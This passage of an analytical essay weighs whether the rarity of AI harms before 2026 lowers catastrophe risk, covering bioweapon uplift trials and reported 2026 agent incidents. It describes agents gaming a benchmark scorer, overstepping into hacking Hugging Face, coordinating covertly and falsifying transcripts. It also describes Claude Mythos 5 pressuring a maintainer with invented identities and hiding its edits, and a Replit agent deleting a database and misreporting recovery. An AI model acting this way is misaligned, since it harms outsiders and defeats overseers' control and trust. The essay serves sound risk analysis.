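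The election record is more relevant to scenarios in which AI gains power by manipulating people, as Geoffrey Hinton feared. It is some evidence against the idea that AI could easily persuade a whole population. But an AI trying to take control might need to persuade only a few engineers or officials, and deepfakes have already worked on that scale, as in the $25 million fraud of 2024. The criminals only had to make a request seem to come from trusted colleagues, without changing anyone's political loyalties.

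The case also gives some reason to trust the people who got it right. After Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023, when many others were alarmed, Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that it would not cause a wave of misinformation, because distribution was the bottleneck. But they could draw on decades of research into how little political messages change votes, and nobody has comparable evidence about AI systems that are more capable than the people trying to control them.

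## AI and biological weapons

Biological weapons link everyday misuse of AI to catastrophe much more directly than election deepfakes do, because a pathogen that spreads could kill a large share of humanity. People who find the record on biological weapons reassuring may be relying on any of three claims:

- Nobody has seen an AI-assisted biological attack.
- Current models give little uplift, which is the increase in a person's ability to do something harmful that comes from using AI, compared with other tools.
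- Future models will give little uplift too.

Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that no AI-enabled biological attack had happened. This is weak evidence about whether AI makes such attacks easier, because biological attacks were already very rare before chatbots existed. A very small risk can grow a lot without leading to an attack within three years.

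### A very low base rate

The Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019. According to *Going Viral*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, 38 of these, or about 0.02%, involved biological weapons. *From pandemics to preparedness* counts 33 for the same years. A specialised database of unconventional weapons had recorded 107 biological incidents by 2017.

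Thirty-eight attacks in 50 years is 0.76 a year, so if AI had doubled the rate throughout 2023–2025, it would have added about 2.3 attacks. Assuming that attacks are independent, the chance of no extra attack would have been about 10%, so the quiet record is fairly good evidence against a doubling that lasted all three years. It is much weaker evidence against a later or smaller effect. If the doubling began only in 2025, when models were much stronger, it would have added 0.76 attacks, and the chance of none would have been 47%. Both percentages also assume that investigators would have discovered that an attacker used a chatbot.

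These sums treat all biological attacks alike, but most attacks in the databases are not the kind people fear from AI. According to *Going Viral*, attackers have most often used agents that do not spread from person to person, and there is no evidence of a successful mass-casualty attack with a contagious agent. Fifty years without such an attack sets only a loose upper limit on their rate, so researchers have to estimate it in other ways.

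Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the chance that one person or a very small group would start an epidemic with an engineered virus. The baseline estimate was 0.15% a year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. Righetti then considered AI that could help plan an attack and enable another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza. With no further safeguards, the estimate rose to about 1% a year, with a range of 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates were lower, at 0.1% without this AI and 0.6% with it.

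If AI had already raised the risk from 0.15% to 1% a year by the start of 2023, the chance of reaching the end of 2025 without such an epidemic would still have been about 97%, compared with 99.6% if AI had made no difference. The likelihood ratio is about 0.97, so the absence of an epidemic is only very weak evidence against an almost sevenfold increase in risk.

### What the public would have heard about

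A failed or abandoned project is much harder to detect than an epidemic. The most detailed public cases come from an AI company rather than from police or prosecutors, and date from after 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which researchers used its Claude models for work that could support biological weapons. The researchers, or the resellers who gave them access, bypassed Anthropic's regional blocks and often hid their identities.

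Anthropic describes the people in the five cases as working scientists, does not assert that they intended harm, and notes that the same research could lead to vaccines or medicines. In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked that work on its stronger models, and the company judged that the weaker ones had given mostly clerical help. In another, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a whole grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox.

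Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in countries it considers adversaries, and found about 35 research efforts. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes all 35 as potentially concerning, but Anthropic itself describes most of them as ordinary civilian science. The company presents its findings as evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls, not that an attack is imminent.

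Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, went further in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, saying that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons and that companies should let only trusted researchers use such capable models. If he is right about those programmes, counts of terrorist attacks leave out some of the most capable people AI could help.

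Anthropic believes no company had published evidence of this kind before. If similar activity took place on AI platforms in 2023–2025, the public would probably not have heard about it.

### Trials of uplift

Researchers can test whether AI helps people with biology without waiting for attacks. The best-known early studies, from the start of 2024, tested planning. The research institute RAND had small teams role-play attackers, and found no significant difference between the plans of those with a chatbot and those with only the internet. OpenAI gave biology questions to 100 people, half with PhDs and half students. Those with GPT-4 gave slightly better answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both studies used models that are now long out of date, and neither tested whether someone with a good written plan could carry it out.

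Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested in a real laboratory whether AI helps novices do biology. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

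The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus widely used in gene therapy. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of success rates | Uncertainty |
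|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval: 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval: 0.74 to 2.62 |

The P value is the chance of seeing an advantage for AI at least this large if AI made no difference. By the usual standard of 0.05, AI did not significantly improve the success rate on any single task among all participants. But the AI group did better on four of the five tasks and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. The estimate for a typical task deserves less weight than the main result, because the researchers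 added that analysis after so few people finished the core tasks.

AI may have helped so little because novices could not tell when it was wrong. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Laboratory work involves a lot of tacit knowledge (skills that people usually learn by watching and practising), which video may teach better than text.

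### What the null result can exclude

The trial is strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not greatly increase what novices could do. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but the AI group's actual rate was far below 40%.

But the trial cannot rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. Because so few people succeeded, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A nonsignificant result was therefore about 64% likely if AI doubled the odds and about 95% likely if it had no effect. The ratio of these two probabilities, the likelihood ratio, is about 0.67, which is only moderate evidence against a doubling. For a tripling of the odds, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the ratio is about 0.28. The evidence against both effects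 is somewhat stronger than these ratios indicate, because the AI group did slightly worse than the other group.

The upper end of the interval for the core tasks, a ratio of 2.62, would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. That is roughly the ten-point rise in Righetti's scenario, but that scenario involves making influenza, which is harder than the tasks in the trial. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, some of their tasks were simpler than the real ones, and they never had to combine the steps into one project. Someone who succeeded in the trial might therefore still fail to make a dangerous virus.

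Other features of the trial could make it understate the danger. The participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and a determined attacker could spend longer than eight weeks. The participants were also novices, who might gain less from AI than skilled people would. In tests by Google and Anthropic, models generally sped up experts' research but confused beginners, and most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about skilled people.

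Stronger models have come out since August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer tools make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences. Help from AI could increase quickly if such mistakes were the main obstacle, but better text would make less difference if people mainly lacked hands-on skill.

### Forecasts before and after the trial

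Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 40% and 30%, while superforecasters' medians were 16% and 8%. The forecasters overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the laboratory, although Benjamin Todd found that most forecasters had underestimated AI's recent progress.

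The participants also estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

That is a small change after such a surprising result, perhaps partly because the forecast covered laboratory accidents and attacks by experts, about which a trial with novices reveals little. The forecast would have changed more if a repeat of the trial had found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without. The forecasters' median estimate would then be 0.7%. They thought this result unlikely, and expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

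*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, an earlier study, tied the risk to AI's test scores instead. The median expert in the study put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of that kind, according to Transformer.

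In Hong and colleagues' trial, access to o3 did not noticeably help participants finish. A high score on a written test is therefore a poor guide to how much a model helps beginners. It might still be a good guide to how much the model helps someone who already knows how to run a laboratory, but nobody has published a comparable trial with experts.

### The developers' thresholds

The trial gave some reason for comfort, but AI developers were becoming more cautious. Anthropic introduced stricter protections against help with weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It describes this as a precaution taken because the model's test results were improving. In September 2026 the company wrote that tests had clearly shown its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could no longer say this of its newest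 models. In December 2025 OpenAI described its GPT-5.2 model as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached only CB-1, but said the judgement about CB-2 was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

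In September Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the higher threshold either. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it.

These judgements do not contradict the trial, because they concern models released about a year later, and because a company may restrict a model when it has not shown that the model is dangerous but cannot rule it out. But they count against the claim that future models will give little uplift, since the company with access to the unrestricted models thinks some of them could already give more than a little.

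Outsiders have reasons to treat the thresholds with care. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic reworded the higher threshold in 2026. The threshold used to cover models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert support. It now covers models that could replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording sounds harder to meet, so a model that falls short of it might have met the old one. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* says the verdict on Mythos 5.1 rested mostly on tests in which people worked with the model and found its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance lacking. Such tests are closer to real use than a multiple-choice quiz, but their results depend on who takes part and how well they use the model.

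The thresholds also affect what the public can use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Low misuse in 2026 could therefore be due to restrictions as much as to weak models, at least among people who do not use open-weight models.

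Those restrictions can change, and they have gaps. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, because it had been stopping too much harmless work. It still blocked requests in areas such as virology and toxicology. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company disclosed that month that the filters had been off for 11 months in its contractors' exchanges with its models. The company also downgraded an assessment it had made in February.

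### Skill, materials and motive

Sceptics think the obstacles that have kept biological attacks rare will mostly remain as AI improves. The trial supports them on skill, since about 95% of the novices failed to complete the core tasks even with AI, a ready-made laboratory and all the materials. A real attacker would also have to obtain the equipment and materials without attracting attention, and then release the weapon effectively. The Aum Shinrikyo cult made the nerve agent sarin, a chemical weapon, but released it so badly on the Tokyo subway in 1995 that it killed 14 people instead of hundreds or thousands.

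The sceptics' best evidence is about motive. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. If skill were the only thing missing, attacks should have become more common as more people acquired it. *Going Viral* adds that a contagious weapon is a bad choice for most terrorists, because they can't control whom it infects and it might kill their own supporters. It appeals mainly to groups that want to destroy most of humanity, and few such groups have existed.

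People who are more worried reply that skill may be a weaker barrier than it looks. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. Making explosives is different from making viruses, so the laboratory trial is more direct evidence about biology. But some of the trial's results also support the paper's argument. More than half of the participants without AI learned to grow human cells in eight weeks, a task that experts had expected to be hard without a teacher. Jasper Götting, who researches biological risk at the nonprofit SecureBio, suspects that some knowledge seems tacit only because the facts are scattered and no person can keep them all in mind, whereas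 an AI model can.

Controls on materials also have gaps. When Transformer published its article, US law did not require companies that make custom DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences.

The rarity of motive is harder to dismiss. It is a good explanation for why past attacks were few, and it keeps the absolute risk low, but it protects people less as more of them become able to carry out an attack. In Righetti's model, between 0.01 and 0.3 people in every million with the relevant background would currently try to make a virus in a given year. The imagined AI increases the number of people who could succeed from about 89,000 to 981,000. Most of the newly capable people would never consider an attack, yet the yearly risk rises about sevenfold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the same argument without numbers, saying that if enough malicious people have an easy way to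 kill millions, one of them will eventually use it.

Even the epidemics in these forecasts would mostly fall far short of a catastrophe. Righetti's central estimate is that a successful attack would kill 2.5 million people, or about 0.03% of humanity. Killing a large share of humanity would probably take a pathogen much worse than the known ones, which is the danger Anthropic's higher threshold is meant to detect. The trial with novices is weak evidence about that danger because it tested whether beginners could follow established methods, not whether AI could help a well-funded team of experts invent something new.

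## AI agents and cyberattacks

Biological attacks are rare partly because few people want to release a deadly virus. An AI agent can do damage without anyone wanting it to, for example by breaking into a computer to finish an ordinary task. People who worried about agents in 2023 and 2024 feared such accidents, as well as criminals using agents for hacking. Both fears still looked exaggerated at the end of 2025, but much better founded by August 2026.

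### What agents did up to the end of 2025

Most agents in 2025 were too unreliable to do much harm on their own. METR rates agents by how long the software tasks they can finish would take a skilled person. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% chance of finishing a task that would take such a person about two hours and 17 minutes. For an 80% chance, the task had to be one the person could do in less than half an hour.

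The best-known accident happened in July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him that nobody could restore the data, but he got it back.

Agents did more damage when people directed them. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. In November it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80–90% of the work. The group broke into only a few. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work.

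Agents had already been involved in a serious incident, the extortion of seventeen victims. But as far as anyone knew, they had not yet chosen and carried out an attack themselves. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face as the first publicly known case of this.

The muted record of 2023–2025 includes only the harms people knew about, and nobody was looking very hard. Anthropic has since found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems during a test in January 2026. The company discovered this only in August, after an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. That is some reassurance about Anthropic's own tests, but it came months after people had begun to cite the muted record.

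Agents' behavior also gave an early sign of risk. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes models that cheated in its tests, for instance by exploiting flaws in the scoring, even though their reasoning showed awareness that users did not want this. The cheating hurt nobody, so it did not add to the count of harms. The year 2025 therefore looks less reassuring when judged by how agents behaved rather than by the damage they did.

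### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw that it must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do (OpenAI, 2026). Most of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that the company never intended to release.

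Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. It let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, examine about 1,300 transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it in less than a week. They divided up work and assigned one another tasks. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

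The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task, but they expected the scoring program to also check how they had obtained it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

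Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and a few destroyed files to stop the transfer of private data. The agents also researched ways to falsify their own transcripts. More than 7% of the transcripts contained at least one false entry, though the false entries the investigators saw were small, obvious experiments. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary with the same title, adds that agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people and were instead trying to fool a scoring program.

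These findings are limited because the investigators relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts and looked almost entirely at 7–13 July. They did not examine how far the breach extended or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so most of what the public knows about the damage comes from the two companies.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials had been accessed without authorisation, but that there was no sign of tampering with the models the public downloads. OpenAI later said the agents had also run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and used four accounts on four other services. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the agents did not affect its customers' data or its products.

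Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what was happening. OpenAI's security staff received the decisive alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.

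### Claude models in British and American tests

Later that month, something similar happened with different models in Britain, where the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was running seven models on simulated computer networks. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

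In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an alert human.

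AISI had allowed the agents to use the internet and turned off the developers' hacking filters. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But Mythos 5 behaved this way even in some runs where it had all it needed to solve the task properly.

The behaviour varied a lot between models. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or 3%. The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. If AISI had tested only those five, standard statistical methods would have suggested a rate below about 7%, which would have been wrong for Mythos 5. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and files that later agents found and used, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

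AISI had in effect treated the absence of past harm as evidence that the risk was low. It gave agents open internet access because it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had also thought it unnecessary to tell well-trained models not to manipulate people. Both decisions were reasonable given how earlier, weaker models had behaved.

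OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic to search its own tests, where it found four incidents, including the one from January. In each, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had given it real access. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used a credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records.

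Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models, since Claude kept saying that everything around it was simulated, but it changed its mind after a closer look. When its researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and says its pre-release checks gave no warning of anything this severe.

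### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that the industry had run tests like OpenAI's for years, and that the difference was how capable the models had become.

Measurements support him. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that in AISI's tests, both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated company network. AISI estimated that this would take human experts several working days. If "several" means three, that is about ten times the length of the tasks GPT-5 could complete with a 50% success rate a year earlier, although the GPT-5 figure comes from METR's software tasks, which are not directly comparable to AISI's networks. On Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability, the two models scored far above the previous trend. The agents could also work for long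 periods, with each run in Anthropic's incidents involving between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

A modest gain in reliability can turn an agent that almost never completes an attack into one that often does. Suppose an intrusion takes 50 steps and a single failure ends it. An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps would complete the intrusion about 8% of the time, and one that succeeds at 99% would complete it about 61% of the time. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the change is less abrupt, but this effect helps explain how several years of little harm could end within a few months.

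More than capability had changed. OpenAI found that unauthorised messages between agents and attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to its internal model. The training had rewarded some of this cheating. OpenAI was also running tens of thousands of agents at once, many with very large reasoning budgets, which gave rare behaviour far more chances to appear.

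The scarcity of serious AI harms so far suggests a low risk of catastrophe only if whatever limited those harms persists as AI gets stronger. For agents, the limit seems to have been mostly a lack of capability, which did not last. The models of 2025 already cheated, but they could do little more than spoil a test. Their failure to break into anyone's servers was almost no evidence about whether stronger models with the same tendency would do so.

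Capability tests were a much better guide than the record of harm. Epoch AI argues that anyone who had followed the benchmarks should have expected models without safeguards to be capable of an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The benchmarks were less useful for predicting that models would actually attack a real company. METR's reports of models deliberately cheating were probably the best clue to that available in 2025.

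### How far the test conditions are reassuring

There is a good case for staying calm about these events. All of them happened in tests, with safeguards switched off, on tasks that called for hacking. OpenAI found that its model's rate of attempts to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Anthropic calculates that the hacking filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. AISI saw no clear indication of similar behaviour outside tests.

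The damage was also limited, and the companies and AISI tightened their controls soon afterwards. On this view, 2026 continued the pattern of earlier years, in which problems appeared while they were still small enough to fix. Results from newer models partly support this. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the later Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But 30% is still a lot, and the newer models acted only after writing that the environment was simulated. Because this was true in the recreation, it is hard to know what they would do in the real world.

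A hundredfold drop is less comforting when companies run agents at enormous scale. If agents attacked outsiders in one of every hundred test runs, the lower rate would still mean 100 attacks in every million runs. Ordinary users rarely ask for anything like an ExploitGym task, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower. The calculation applies better to companies and governments that use agents for security work.

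Safeguards are also weakest inside laboratories, where the strongest models are. Developers test new models internally before adding the protections that customers get, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. AISI concludes that harm can now come from capable agents inside a laboratory as well as from people who misuse a public product. The harms that did not appear in 2023–2025 were mostly ones expected from public products, so their absence is poor evidence about what happens inside laboratories.

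Open-weight models add to the difficulty because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Schneier argues in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that many models could have done the same with the right software around them, and that governments should give up on control and concentrate on defence. Epoch AI's evidence suggests he overstated how widespread this ability was. In July it reported that open-weight models could not yet hack as well as Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the open model GLM-5.2 was comparable to closed models from four to seven months earlier. That gap still leaves fairly little time to prepare.

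People caught only some of these problems early. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, a volunteer turned down the malicious code, and AISI stopped its tests within an hour of the first alert. But OpenAI's agents had been using message boards since May, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. Anthropic also tried out a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning to catch sabotage and recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's account that nothing was real. The problems were small when they came to light partly because the agents were pursuing a test score and hardly any of them tried to hide from people.

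Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned worried people against claiming too much. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* quotes his suspicion that OpenAI had not given some of the models any alignment training, meaning training intended to make a model follow its developers' intentions. If so, the attack does not show that such training fails. His point was fair in July, but the Anthropic cases weaken it because Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were finished products that had received alignment training.

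Another sceptical view is that AI companies benefit from frightening stories about their own models. Lawfare accepts that the attack was real and that OpenAI did not stage it, but calls the company's response "criti-hype", meaning criticism that also advertises the technology's power. This may be partly right, but OpenAI also paused some of its most valuable training, which would be a costly step to take for publicity.

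### What developers and officials did

OpenAI called the attack a warning shot. It shut down the internal model, paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also began to require automatic monitoring of models' reasoning in any training or test where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the training or test.

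Anthropic added tests based on its own incidents and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation. AISI now requires its researchers to justify internet access for each test and is building monitors that can block an agent while it is running. These changes are sensible, but each mainly addresses the kind of failure that had just occurred.

More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter on 28 July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development. No AI incident of 2023–2025 had drawn so broad a response from inside the companies. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes two bills introduced in Congress around the same time. One would let the government suspend work on models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, and the other would require developers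 to be able to shut their systems down. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that the attack also prompted questions from Congress and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. All of these bills are still a long way from becoming law.

### Who changed their estimates

What OpenAI did comes close to an event that the 2023 adversarial collaboration asked about, in which developers try to disable an expensive AI that has sought power. The concerned group had thought this six times as likely by 2030 as the sceptics had. For someone who starts out finding the worried and relaxed views equally likely, a likelihood ratio of 6 would raise the estimated probability of catastrophe from 15.5% to about 26%. The absence of a warning shot through 2025 would have lowered it by less than half a percentage point.

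That is an upper limit, because the agents took over computers to pass a test, and a strict judge might not call that seeking power. The participants also expected to react less strongly, and the concerned group's answers imply a rise of only about nine percentage points.

Some people who studied the attack became much more worried. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had been wrong about its scale, how much the agents communicated, their goals, their willingness to sacrifice their own results for the group, and their attempts to falsify records. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt to her more than halfway to an AI takeover. She expects that within another six months agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, which could then recruit the more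 powerful models that come after it. She gives no probability of catastrophe, and concedes that the July agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky.

*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* was written by an employee of an AI safety organisation who had previously put the chance of catastrophe at 5–15%, a figure they describe as a matter of "vibes". They had also laughed at the idea that an AI would break out in the middle of a laboratory test. They now regard a serious loss of control as the default outcome unless society responds, though they still think it more likely than not that society will avoid it. They do not offer a new figure.

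A published risk estimate can also change for reasons that have little to do with new evidence. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* updates an estimate that was 3.38% a year earlier, and most of the rise came from a change of method. The author first estimates the risk from their own arguments, then adjusts the result for other people's views and possible bias. The unadjusted figure rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%, and adjusting it as heavily as before would have given a final estimate of roughly 4%. The incidents even made the author more hopeful in one respect, because they suggested that dangers would emerge gradually and that people would pay attention.

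That author gives 60% of the weight to superforecasters, whose median estimate was a 0.88% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. This was higher than in earlier rounds of the same survey. But they answered in May and June 2026, so their estimates do not reflect the events of July.

Scott Alexander reports at Astral Codex Ten that the employees' letter made Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, more optimistic about an international slowdown, and that this raised his estimate of humanity's chance of survival by several percentage points. The reaction seems to have mattered more to him than the attack. A frightening incident can therefore lower someone's catastrophe estimate if the response is better than they expected. Some concerned participants in the 2023 study reacted to politics in the same way.

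Others read the small amount of damage as good news. Marginal Revolution's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) called the attack "the first truly concerning security breach" by AI, a year after the blog approvingly reprinted David Sacks's dismissal of the "Doomer narratives". But according to Alexander, the economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes the blog, also thought the limited damage showed that such attacks were not so bad. Alexander objects that a mild cough does not make a newly discovered cancer less serious. The limited damage is some evidence for Cowen's view of this kind of attack, since a rogue agent might have done far worse on its first attempt, but it is much weaker evidence about agents with goals beyond a test score.

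The incident barely changed Alexander's own view. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and Alexander could not see why someone who had read the arguments about AI risk would be surprised. Anyone who was already nearly certain that agents would one day do this should indeed learn little when it happens. By the same reasoning, if they had expected it by 2025, its absence that year should have made them doubt their timing.

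## Competing explanations of why the feared harms were rare

AI agents did little damage before 2026 mainly because they were too weak, a limit that better models have since removed. Deepfakes seem to have changed few elections because political messages of any kind change few votes, and better models made no obvious difference to that in 2026. Whether other harms stay low as AI gets stronger depends on whether weak models or something else held them back.

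### Five explanations

| Why harm was rare | What to expect as models improve | What it implies about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Models were not capable enough | Harm rises, perhaps suddenly, once models can finish the task | No lasting reassurance, though the danger may come later than people feared |
| Safeguards worked | Harm stays low while safeguards keep up and cover every dangerous model | A lower estimate, if safeguards will also work on much stronger models |
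| Few people wanted to do the harm | Attempts stay rare, but more of them succeed | A somewhat lower estimate for misuse, but not for AI that acts on its own |
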